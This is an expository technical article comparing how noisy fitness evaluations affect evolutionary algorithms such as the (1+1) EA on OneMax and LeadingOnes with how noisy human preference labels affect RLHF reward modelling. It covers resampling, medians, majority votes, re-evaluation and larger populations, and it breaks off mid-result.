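# Noisy fitness in evolutionary search and noisy human feedback: do resampling and larger populations carry over?

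## Selection by an unreliable score: the two procedures

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It makes random changes to a candidate solution, gives each new candidate a score called its fitness, and keeps the best-scoring ones. Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model after its initial training. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. Both procedures select by a score that is sometimes wrong. A fitness value may come from an imprecise simulation or a physical test, and a human rater may be tired, careless or badly informed.

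Theorists of evolutionary algorithms have studied noisy fitness for more than twenty years. They have proved how much random error particular algorithms can tolerate and analysed two remedies. One is resampling, or evaluating the same candidate several times and combining the results. The other is a larger population, with more candidates kept or created in each round. People who train language models could apply both to human feedback, by collecting several ratings of each comparison or by comparing more responses at once. Because few authors have compared the two fields, many steps in the comparison are inferences, not published results.

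### The (1+1) EA

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, called the (1+1) EA, keeps one candidate, the parent, and makes one child from it in each round. Candidates are strings of n bits. The algorithm makes the child by copying the parent and flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

The usual first test problem is OneMax, in which the fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. A person who knows the rule can write down the best string at once. The algorithm has no access to the rule and receives only a score for each string it submits, which makes OneMax a clean test of how far selection by score can get. Four rounds on a string of eight bits might go like this, with the fitness in brackets:

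| Round | Parent | Bits flipped | Child | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101000 (3) | 8th | 01101001 (4) | child replaces parent |
| 2 | 01101001 (4) | 2nd | 00101001 (3) | parent stays |
| 3 | 01101001 (4) | 1st and 3rd | 11001001 (4) | child replaces parent |
| 4 | 11001001 (4) | 4th | 11011001 (5) | child replaces parent |

In the third round the child scores the same as its parent and replaces it, because ties go to the child. Progress slows towards the end. Once the string has seven ones, a child improves on it only if mutation flips the last zero and nothing else. This has probability (1/8)(7/8)⁷, or about 5%, so the last step takes about twenty rounds on average.

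Theorists measure an algorithm by its runtime, the expected number of fitness evaluations before it finds the optimum, and study how that number grows with n. Without noise, the (1+1) EA solves OneMax in a time of order n log n. A runtime is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and superpolynomial if it eventually outgrows every fixed power. Theorists count noise as tolerable for an algorithm if the runtime stays polynomial, and as too strong if the runtime becomes superpolynomial.

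A second test problem, LeadingOnes, counts only the ones before the first zero:

$$\text{LeadingOnes}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{i} x_j$$

The string 11011001 scores 5 on OneMax but 2 on LeadingOnes, because LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero. The algorithm therefore has to get the bits right in order, which takes time of order n² without noise. A mistake can also lower the score more. If the first bit of 11011001 flips, the OneMax score drops from 5 to 4, while the LeadingOnes score drops from 2 to 0. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, calls LeadingOnes a prime example of a problem very susceptible to noise, because one disruptive change can set the algorithm far back and recovery may take a long time.

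### What a wrong evaluation does

The parent at the end of the table, 11011001, has five ones. If its next child loses the first of them, the child is 01011001, with fitness 4, and correct scores would keep the parent. But a faulty evaluation might instead score a slightly altered copy of the child, such as 01111001, in which the third bit has flipped. The copy has five ones, so the child receives a 5, ties with its parent and replaces it. The error changed only the copy, so the algorithm now holds 01011001, which has four ones, and nothing in the recorded scores shows that it has gone backwards. As Sudholt points out, a worse child can win because its own score is too high, because its parent's is too low, or both.

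If the algorithm stores the mistaken 5, later children must score at least 5 to be accepted, although the parent is worth only 4. If it re-evaluates the parent in every round, the mistaken 5 disappears, but each new evaluation can also be wrong. Most theorems assume re-evaluation. The usual reason, given in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024), is that an algorithm with an overrated parent may get stuck for a long time while all the children appear worse. Antipov and Doerr (2024) challenge that convention in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*.

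The theorems mostly use a few simple models of error. Under one-bit noise, the evaluation has probability q of scoring a copy of the string with exactly one randomly chosen bit flipped, instead of the string itself. Under bit-wise noise, each bit of the copy flips independently with probability q/n, where n is the string's length. Antipov and Doerr note that the expected number of flipped bits is q in both models. On an eight-bit string with q = 0.5, however, one-bit noise corrupts half of all evaluations, while bit-wise noise corrupts about 40% of them, some by two or more bits. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova say researchers generally regard the bit-wise model as more realistic because it allows the noisy score to differ from the true one by any amount.

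Additive Gaussian noise alters the score instead of the string, by adding to the true fitness a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If two strings differ by one point of true fitness and σ = 1, the worse string scores higher in about 24% of comparisons. The standard terms are prior noise for noise that alters the string before evaluation, and posterior noise for noise that alters the score afterwards (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018, *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*).

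All of this assumes, as Sudholt states explicitly, that all applications of noise are independent, so the error in each evaluation is unrelated to earlier errors and to the errors of other candidates. Both remedies depend on this assumption. Resampling the same string can only help if the second evaluation does not simply repeat the first one's error. The (1+λ) EA, the simplest algorithm with a larger population, makes λ children in each round and compares the best-scoring one with the parent. If one error inflated the scores of all the bad children together, making more children would give little protection.

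### Preference training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's instructions. The developer then collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

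The raw material is a set of comparisons. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a rater reads both, and the rater's record of which is better is the preference label. (Some studies also allow a tie, or a scale from "much better" to "much worse".) A label carries no score. It records that response A beat response B, and the developer has to work back from many such verdicts to a number for each response. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

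$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, two points 88%, and three points 95%. The model therefore allows for inconsistent raters, who will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response, and do so more often when the scores are close.

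The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, the loss to be minimised is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))}$$

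If the reward model already puts the chosen response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13 and there is little left to correct. If it puts the chosen response two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the push on the score gap is about seven times as strong. This lets the model learn from its mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label on an easy pair has a stronger effect on the gap than a right one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point for raters who give scores instead of choices. It proves that the expected training loss is a weighted average of the loss against the true preference and the loss against wrong labels, where the weight on wrong labels is the probability of error, so a model trained on data with frequent errors learns to fit those errors.

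Human raters usually take no part in the last step, policy training, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model being trained. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to raise the scores. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty limits how far the language model can change to raise a score that may be wrong.

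One widely used algorithm for this step makes the selection explicit. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as a variant of an older method called PPO. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of G responses, and each response receives a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group, by the formula that *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses as its baseline:

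$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group} + \epsilon}$$

Here A is the "advantage" of response i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best response more probable and the worst less probable, and the two average ones contribute nothing. *RePO* (2025) points out a limitation of this method: if all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would give no learning signal.

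The rewards in GRPO often come from an automatic checker, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. They can also come from a trained reward model, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses one with eight responses per prompt. Such a group of responses is the closest thing in preference training to a generation of offspring. The likeness is only partial, because the (1+1) EA and its relatives keep the winning string itself, while GRPO keeps no response and only shifts the probabilities with which the model writes the next ones.

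### How often raters disagree

The true scores of the responses are unknown, so researchers usually estimate the noise in human feedback from how often people disagree. Yan and colleagues gave the same 209 comparisons to trained in-house experts and to people hired from the general public, who labeled each one "better", "same" or "worse". The two groups gave the same label in 70% of cases. They contradicted each other in 4.5%, with one group choosing "better" and the other "worse". In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference where the other saw none. Among samples with a better-or-worse verdict, the groups agreed on 77% and contradicted each other on 6.5%.

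Experts often disagree even when they put considerable effort into each comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built on real professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement also depends a good deal on the subject. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was close to 80% on 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% range that the paper cites for comparison. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), agreement on which of two arguments was more persuasive was only 56%, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers conversations about dementia care, with three raters for each of 400 comparisons. It reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance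 (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), and found a value of 0.52, which it calls moderate.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the response much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Comparing the 68% with the 70% agreement between groups can't establish that most disagreement comes from individual inconsistency, because the tasks and rating scales were different and 75 comparisons leave a margin of at least ten percentage points either way. The gap between "much" and "slightly" fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which close pairs produce the least stable labels.

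Some estimates of the share of wrong labels are higher. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, and 48% of those in SHP, which derives its preferences from votes on Reddit. In HelpSteer, a set of human ratings from Nvidia, it flagged under 4%. These are only suspected errors. Cleanlab works from a model's predictions, so it can flag a label because the rater made a mistake or because the model cannot predict what people prefer. The second explanation is hard to dismiss when the rate is near one half for a choice between two options, as in SHP. The differences between datasets probably reflect how they were created as much as how careful their raters were.

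Agreement rates are sounder evidence, but they do not measure accuracy either. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, that raters must choose one of the two responses, and that each rater errs with probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

An agreement rate of 70% then gives an e of about 0.18, so each rater is right in about 82% of cases, considerably more than the agreement rate. Agreement of 80% would give an e of 0.11, and 56% an e of 0.33. The 70% from Yan and colleagues can't be put straight into the formula, because their annotators could also answer "same".

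All of these estimates assume that the raters make mistakes independently. If half of each rater's mistakes are shared by the other, 70% agreement means an error rate of 30%. With no assumption about shared mistakes, 70% agreement is compatible with any error rate from 15% to 85%. Even under independence, the equation has a second solution, e = 0.82, in which the raters usually agree because both are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone can't rule this out.

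### The question

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard preference training assumes that for any two responses to a prompt, there is a fixed probability that one is preferred. It treats disagreement between raters as noise around that probability, so enough labels will recover the underlying preference. Under this favourable assumption, a preference label is much like a noisy fitness evaluation. Do resampling and larger populations then do for human feedback what they provably do for evolutionary search?

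The optimistic answer is that the remedies carry over, so more ratings per comparison and more responses per prompt will reduce the error, as resampling and larger populations do on OneMax. A more guarded answer is that they reduce only the random part of the error, and not the mistakes that raters share, repeat when asked again, or make consistently in one direction. The most sceptical answer is that much disagreement is not error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research in which differing labels reflect ambiguous texts and differing values, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether every label expresses a real preference. If they are right, some comparisons have no true score for extra ratings to estimate.

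## How noise breaks evolutionary search, and what repeated evaluation repairs

The (1+1) EA tolerates very little noise. Stefan Droste proved in 2004 that its runtime on OneMax under one-bit noise stays polynomial only while the noise rate q is at most of order log(n)/n, and becomes superpolynomial above that. Gießen and Kötzing later showed, as Sudholt recounts, that the runtime keeps its noise-free order of n log n as long as q is at most of order 1/n. Their proof of the superpolynomial part excludes noise rates very close to 1. The tolerable share of faulty evaluations therefore shrinks as the string gets longer. The value of log(n)/n is about 4.6% at n = 100 and 0.7% at n = 1,000, although the theorem fixes the threshold only up to a constant factor. These results assume the algorithm re-evaluates the parent in every round.

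### Where the OneMax threshold comes from

A rough calculation, much simpler than the proofs, gives the same threshold. Suppose the parent has k zeros left, with k small compared with n. Each zero flips with probability 1/n, and the other bits all stay unchanged with probability about 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718. Mutation therefore flips one zero and nothing else with probability about k/(en). The resulting child is better than its parent and nearly always replaces it.

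Mutation can also flip a single one and nothing else. Since almost all the bits are ones, this has probability of about 1/e. The child is then one point worse, and correct scores would keep it out. But if noise lowers the parent's score by a point, the two scores are equal and the child wins the tie. Near the optimum this happens with probability of about q. In each round, then,

$$P(\text{gain}) \approx \frac{k}{en}, \qquad P(\text{loss}) \approx \frac{q}{e}$$

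The two probabilities are equal when k = qn. A string with more zeros than that tends to improve, and a string with fewer tends to get worse, so the search settles at around qn zeros. If q is below 1/n, qn is less than one, and the algorithm reaches the optimum easily. If q is larger, the algorithm needs a series of lucky steps to remove the last qn zeros.

The same two probabilities show how much luck the search needs to reach the optimum. In the long run, the number of zeros follows a Poisson distribution with mean qn, so the string is all ones in a fraction e^(−qn) of rounds. Apart from polynomial factors, the wait for the optimum is therefore of order e^(qn). When q = c·ln(n)/n, this equals n^c, which is polynomial. When qn grows faster than log n, the wait grows faster than any power of n. For a string of 1,000 bits, a noise rate of 0.1% leaves about one zero on average, and the string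 is all ones in more than a third of rounds. At 1%, it has about ten zeros on average and is all ones in roughly one round in 20,000. At 3%, it is all ones in fewer than one round in a trillion.

Because worse children replace their parents mainly through ties, a stricter acceptance rule also helps. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) studies rules that let a child replace its parent only if it scores better by at least a set margin. With a margin of one point, the (1+1) EA with re-evaluation tolerates one-bit noise at rates up to at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, whatever the length of the string. If the algorithm accepts one-point improvements only occasionally, it tolerates one-bit noise at any rate.

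The balance between gains and losses also explains the threshold under Gaussian noise. A child that is one point worse than its parent beats it with probability of roughly exp(−1/(4σ²)), which falls to 1/n when σ² = 1/(4 ln n). This matches the proven threshold. Roostapour and colleagues report a polynomial runtime for σ² up to 1/(4 log n) and a superpolynomial one for σ² of c/(4 log n) or more, for any c above 1. At n = 100, the threshold σ is about 0.23, less than a quarter of the difference between neighbouring fitness values.

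### Why LeadingOnes is more fragile

On LeadingOnes, Sudholt proved that for noise rates up to one half the runtime is

$$\Theta(n^2) \cdot \exp\left(\Theta(\min(qn^2, n))\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The first part is the runtime without noise, and the exponential is the slowdown. The runtime is polynomial while q is at most of order log(n)/n², a factor of n below the OneMax threshold, and it is exponential in n once q reaches the order of 1/n. Earlier work had left a gap between those two rates.

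Without noise, the algorithm needs about n² rounds. The probability that no faulty evaluation occurs in that time is about e^(−qn²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The upper bound follows because, at worst, the algorithm has to wait for one such stretch. For very high noise rates, Sudholt uses a separate argument to show that the slowdown is at most exponential in n.

On LeadingOnes, one error can undo nearly all of the algorithm's progress. Sudholt shows that once a constant fraction of the string is in place, each round has a probability of order q of cutting the score by more than half. Suppose a string of 100 bits has 90 leading ones and the thirtieth flips to zero. Its score drops to 29. The ones from position 31 onwards are still there, and flipping the thirtieth bit back would make them all count again. But mutation takes about 270 rounds on average to flip that one bit and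 no other. Until then, the later bits don't affect the score, so the algorithm keeps accepting mutations that turn them into zeros. By the time mutation restores the thirtieth bit, much of the earlier progress has usually gone.

### Averaging several evaluations

Resampling directly reduces the error in each comparison. The algorithm evaluates a string m times and uses the average as its fitness. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the average has variance σ²/m. Resampling requires m times as many evaluations.

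Under Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the worse of two strings one point apart in fitness wins about 24% of single comparisons. Averaging four evaluations of each string reduces this to 8%, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.2%. The standard deviation of the average only halves when the number of evaluations, m, quadruples, but the probability of choosing the wrong string falls much faster because large Gaussian errors are rare.

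*Analysis of runtime of optimization algorithms for noisy functions over discrete codomains* (Akimoto, Astete-Morales and Teytaud, 2015) uses that fast decline to prove a general theorem. The theorem applies to any algorithm whose runtime T on the noise-free problem is known, provided the fitness values are discrete, as on OneMax. *Evolutionary and Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe, 2023) states the result for Gaussian noise, where about σ² log T samples per evaluation are enough to restore the noise-free behaviour, for a total runtime of about σ² T log T.

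The logarithm arises because the algorithm makes T evaluations and all of them have to be right. The proof asks for each average to lie within a quarter of a point of the true fitness. The probability that an average of k evaluations misses this target is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{k}{32\sigma^2}\right)$$

To keep the chance of even one miss among T averages small, k has to grow in proportion to σ² log T. Suppose σ = 1 and a noise-free algorithm needs 10,000 evaluations to succeed with 95% probability. The theorem, as Roostapour and colleagues state it, then guarantees success with at least 90% probability if each evaluation is repeated 412 times. If the algorithm needs a million evaluations, the number of repeats rises only to 560.

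These numbers are safe but larger than necessary. On OneMax, averaging only has to bring the noise variance below the (1+1) EA's threshold of 1/(4 log n), which suggests about 19 repeats for σ = 1 and n = 100.

The guarantee is much weaker if the noise is not Gaussian. When Akimoto and co-authors assume only that the errors average to zero and have finite variance, the total runtime grows with the square of the noise-free runtime. An algorithm that needs 10,000 evaluations without noise would need on the order of 100 million with it. Noise with finite variance can still include rare, very large errors, and one such error can distort an average of many accurate evaluations.

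### How many repeats are enough

*Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first proof for OneMax with one-bit noise used 4n³ evaluations of each string, enough for a polynomial runtime at every noise rate. At n = 100, that is four million evaluations per string, too many to be practical. The paper also cites a later proof that needs only three evaluations per string when the noise rate reaches 1.

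The second figure makes sense because the errors mostly cancel. If every evaluation flips a bit, then near the optimum it nearly always flips a one, so parent and child both score one point too low and the comparison between them is still correct. A child that is one point worse can win only if noise flips one of the few remaining zeros in at least two of its three evaluations. At a noise rate of one half, the errors cancel less reliably. In about one in 64 comparisons, all three evaluations of the parent are a point too low while all three of the child's are right. This produces a tie, which the child wins. By the rough balance used earlier, the search would settle at around n/64 zeros, which is too many for long strings, so three evaluations can't be assumed safe at every noise rate.

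Qian, Bian and colleagues proved in *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) that sampling also raises the level of bit-wise noise the search can tolerate. On LeadingOnes with a noise rate of 1, about n⁴ log n samples reduce the runtime from exponential to polynomial. Taking many more samples makes it exponential again, for a reason unrelated to random error.

In practice, the best number of repeats depends on the length of the string. Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, studied a close relative of the (1+1) EA that flips exactly one random bit in each round. They used Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and derived an exact formula for the expected number of evaluations. With ten bits, repeats only increase that number, from 206 when the algorithm evaluates each string once per round to 239 with two evaluations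 and 612 with ten. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so even an erratic search soon comes across the best one.

With 100 bits, however, repeats help. Their formula gives an expected total of about seven trillion evaluations without repeats and about 14,000 with ten repeats. Comparisons based on only two evaluations are too unreliable for the search to keep ninety-odd correct bits while it looks for the last few. Liu and colleagues found that the best number of repeats grows with the length of the string, and concluded that in high dimensions resampling "makes the difference between success and failure".

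A fixed number of repeats also wastes evaluations on easy comparisons. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes several rules that vary the number, including one that evaluates a candidate until the standard error of its average falls below a chosen limit. Another popular method evaluates two candidates a few times and adds evaluations only until the difference between them is clear. Qian and colleagues constructed a version of OneMax on which neither a larger population nor any fixed sample size works, but adaptive sampling cuts the runtime exponentially. The example is artificial, but it gave adaptive sampling its first theoretical support.

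### Medians and majority votes

A few extreme errors can distort a mean. Suppose five evaluations of a LeadingOnes string with a true fitness of 80 return 80, 80, 12, 80 and 45. Their mean is 59.4, but their median, the middle value in sorted order, is 80. Doerr and Sutton (2019) prove in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean* that using the median instead of the mean can decide whether the search succeeds.

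Their condition limits how often evaluations are wrong, but not by how much. For whole-number fitness values, the probability that an evaluation is at least half a point too high must be no more than 1/2 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero, and the same must hold for evaluations at least half a point too low. The median can be at least half a point too high only if at least half of the samples are. Since the probability of this error is below 1/2 for each sample, the probability that at least half of the samples have it falls exponentially with the number of samples. On the order of log n samples are therefore enough to recover the true fitness with high probability, and the runtime rises only by a logarithmic factor.

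*On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (Bian, Qian and Yu, 2019) describes two cases, given by Doerr and Sutton, in which averaging fails. The first is OneMax with noise from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance. The average of a thousand Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging does not reduce the noise. With high probability, the (1+1) EA takes superpolynomial time with the mean but polynomial time with the median. The second is LeadingOnes when slightly less than half of all evaluations score a badly altered copy of the solution. A median of order log n samples is enough, whereas the runtime with the mean is superpolynomial even with up to about n/log² n samples.

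Medians have limits too. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe point out that under Gaussian noise the median does significantly better than the mean only when the variance is small. With σ = 10, 48% of evaluations are at least half a point too high, which leaves an ε of only 0.02, so the median needs a great many samples. Bian and colleagues construct a noisy problem on which the median fails and the mean works. This can happen whenever better candidates don't have higher medians. Suppose one candidate scores 0 in 60% of evaluations and 10 in the rest, and a better one scores 0 in 60% and 20 in the rest. Both medians are 0, so only the mean can separate them.

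When each evaluation is a yes-or-no verdict, taking the median amounts to taking a majority vote. This is the natural form of resampling for preference labels. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Three votes give the wrong answer if all three are wrong or exactly two are:

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216$$

The same calculation for larger panels gives:

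| Independent votes | Probability that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.099 |
| 25 | 0.017 |

Taking nine votes instead of one cuts the error rate to a third. The early gains are modest. The second and third votes together remove 8.4 percentage points of error, and the fourth and fifth remove another 5.3. For large panels, however, the error falls exponentially with the number of votes. The table assumes that the votes are independent and that each is right more often than wrong.

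### The case against re-evaluating

All the thresholds above are for an algorithm that evaluates the parent afresh in every round. Antipov and Doerr argue that this habit causes much of the damage. They analysed a (1+1) EA that evaluates each string once, when it first appears, and keeps that score for as long as the string remains the parent. Their simplest setting combines one-bit noise at rate q with a mutation that always flips exactly one random bit. They prove that the average number of rounds before the algorithm finds the optimum of LeadingOnes and evaluates it correctly is no more than

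$$n^2 \cdot \frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2} \; + \; \frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For n = 100 and q = 0.3, the first term is 13,000/0.49, or about 26,531, and the second is 0.6. The bound is therefore about 26,500 rounds, less than three times the 10,000 that the same formula gives without noise. With re-evaluation, the same noise rate makes the runtime exponential in n.

The proof tracks whether the parent's stored score is correct, too high or too low compared with its true fitness. In each round, a correct score develops each kind of error with probability at most q/n, and a wrong score becomes correct again with probability at least (1−q)/n. Errors are therefore about as easy to repair as to make, and on average at most (1+q)/(1−q) rounds pass between one round with a correct score and the next, or 1.86 rounds for q = 0.3. When the score is correct, the algorithm makes progress with probability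 at least (1−q)/n, by flipping the first zero in a round where noise does not affect the evaluation. Each improvement therefore takes at most n/(1−q) correct-score rounds on average, and at most n improvements are needed. Multiplying these two numbers by the average gap between correct-score rounds gives the main term of the bound.

An algorithm can recover from a mistaken score without re-evaluating the string. Suppose it holds 11011001, which has a LeadingOnes score of 2, and noise flips the third bit during evaluation, so the algorithm stores a score of 5. It will then reject nearly all children, which is the reason people usually give for re-evaluating. But the string is only one bit away from one that deserves a 5. Once mutation flips the third bit and the child is evaluated without noise, the algorithm holds 11111001 with a correct score of 5. The mistaken score delays the algorithm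 by about as long as the wait for any other useful mutation.

Re-evaluation would remove the mistaken 5 in the next round, but it risks a worse mistake in every round. A parent with 90 leading ones out of 100 scores too low whenever noise flips one of those 90 bits, which happens in 27% of evaluations at q = 0.3. An inferior child can then easily replace the parent, and near the optimum most mutations that affect the score produce inferior children. Without re-evaluation, a good parent that has received a correct score keeps it.

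In Antipov and Doerr's experiments, the version without re-evaluation did far better than the version with it. They used strings of up to 512 bits, the standard mutation operator and bit-wise noise, with 128 runs for each setting and a limit of 100n² rounds. When noise flipped an average of one bit per evaluation, the version with re-evaluation got less than 10% of the way to the optimum on 512-bit strings. The version without it found the optimum within the limit in all but one run across all string lengths, and that run took about 1.4 times the limit. When noise flipped an average of 1/n bits per evaluation, the version without re-evaluation took about 0.86n² rounds, the same as without noise, while the version with re-evaluation never finished on 512-bit strings.

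The proof covers only LeadingOnes. Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other problems because the mechanism isn't specific to this one, but it does require that mutation can easily reach a string whose true fitness is at least the mistaken score. This is why their theorem for bit-wise noise needs the noise to flip fewer bits on average than mutation does. If Gaussian noise gave a OneMax string ten points too many, a single mutation would be unlikely to make up the difference, and the algorithm could be stuck for a very long time. An older result favors re-evaluation. An ant-colony algorithm, which builds solutions step by step from the traces of earlier ones, essentially cannot solve certain shortest-path problems with random delays unless it re-evaluates its best solution.

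Re-evaluating a parent in each round replaces its old score with a single new one that is no more accurate, so every round brings another chance of a bad error. Averaging instead combines all the evaluations, so the score becomes more reliable as they accumulate. Liu and colleagues tested an algorithm that re-evaluates the parent in each round but adds the result to a running average of all its earlier evaluations. The longer a parent survives, the more accurate its score becomes, and on long strings this algorithm needed far fewer evaluations than the version that kept only the newest score.

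## How larger populations withstand noise

A large offspring population has much the same effect as resampling, because some of the children are identical to their parent. When mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n, a child is an exact copy with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 1/e, or 37%. If the (1+λ) EA makes 20 children in a round, about seven are copies, so the algorithm scores the parent's string about eight times, including the re-evaluation of the parent. The other 13 children are new strings, and any of them may be an improvement. Using all 20 evaluations on a single child would test only one new string.

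### One correct copy can be enough

Suppose each evaluation has a 30% chance of error, and an error always makes a string look worse than it is. A worse child then can't outscore a correctly evaluated copy of the parent, so the algorithm loses ground only if every copy receives a wrong score. With exactly 20/e copies, the probability of this would be about 0.3^7.4, or 0.0001. The real figure is higher because the number of copies varies. Sudholt proves that noise affects the parent and all its copies with probability at most

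$$q\left(1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n (1-q)\right)^{\lambda}$$

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that a given child is not a correctly evaluated copy, and the q in front accounts for the parent's evaluation. For λ = 20 and q = 0.3, the result is about 0.0026 for the children alone and 0.0008 with the parent included. About two thirds of the probability comes from the roughly 3% of rounds that produce three copies or fewer.

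Even so, 0.0008 is far lower than the chance of a wrong majority vote, which is 0.017 at the same error rate even with 25 votes. This is because a single correct evaluation is enough here, while a majority vote needs more than half of its votes to be right.

One-bit noise can also make a string look better than it is. If mutation flips one of the leading ones on LeadingOnes and noise flips the same bit back during evaluation, the damaged child gets its parent's score and can replace the parent. Extra copies of the parent don't prevent this, but it is rare because noise flips that particular bit with a probability of only q/n.

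Sudholt uses this to prove that the (1+λ) EA solves LeadingOnes at noise rates up to one half in

$$O\left(n^2 \cdot e^{O(qn/\lambda)}\right)$$

evaluations, provided that λ is at least 3.42 log₂ n (23 children for n = 100) and at most of order n. The exponent is roughly the number of setbacks to expect in the time that a successful run takes. For the (1+1) EA, it was qn². With λ children, a run takes about n²/λ rounds and the probability of a setback falls to order q/n, which gives qn/λ. For n = 100 and q = 0.3, qn² is 3,000, while qn/λ with 23 children is 1.3.

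In Sudholt's experiments with 100-bit strings, nearly all runs of the (1+1) EA reached the limit of 100,000 rounds at a noise rate of 1/64. With eight children per round, the algorithm was efficient at a rate of 1/4, and with 16 it was efficient at 1/2. The limit counted rounds, so the larger populations could use up to 16 times as many evaluations, but that difference is small compared with an exponential slowdown.

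The argument from copies is much weaker on OneMax. There, noise can make up the missing point by turning any zero into a one, not just by repairing the damaged bit. This happens often in a string with many zeros, and choosing the best-scoring child favours children with inflated scores. Gaussian noise makes the problem worse. With σ = 10, the largest of 20 independent errors averages about +19 points, and the largest of 1,000 about +32, so the winner may be almost any child. Antipov and colleagues consider proofs based on one correct copy hard to extend to the more common noise models.

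### Logarithmic populations on OneMax

Gießen and Kötzing gave early proofs that populations help on OneMax under one-bit noise. One algorithm they studied, the (μ+1) EA, keeps μ candidates. Each round, it makes one child from a randomly chosen candidate and discards the lowest-scoring of the μ + 1 candidates, so a good candidate disappears only if it looks worse than all the others. Roostapour and colleagues report that μ ≥ 12 log(15n)/q is enough for the algorithm to find the optimum in about μn log n rounds. For the (1+λ) EA, the proof requires λ ≥ max(24, 12/q) · n log n.

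With natural logarithms, n = 100 and noise in every evaluation (q = 1), these conditions require 88 parents or about 11,000 children. With less noise (q = 0.1), they require larger populations, of 878 parents or about 55,000 children. Antipov and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. They also note that the guaranteed runtime of the (1+λ) EA is at least of order n³ log n, far above its runtime without noise. They take both as signs that nobody yet fully understood the problem.

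In 2024 they proved a much stronger result for bit-wise noise. For any constant q, the (1+λ) EA with λ ≥ C ln n solves OneMax in an expected number of evaluations of order

$$n\log n + n\lambda\,\frac{\log\log\lambda}{\log\lambda}$$

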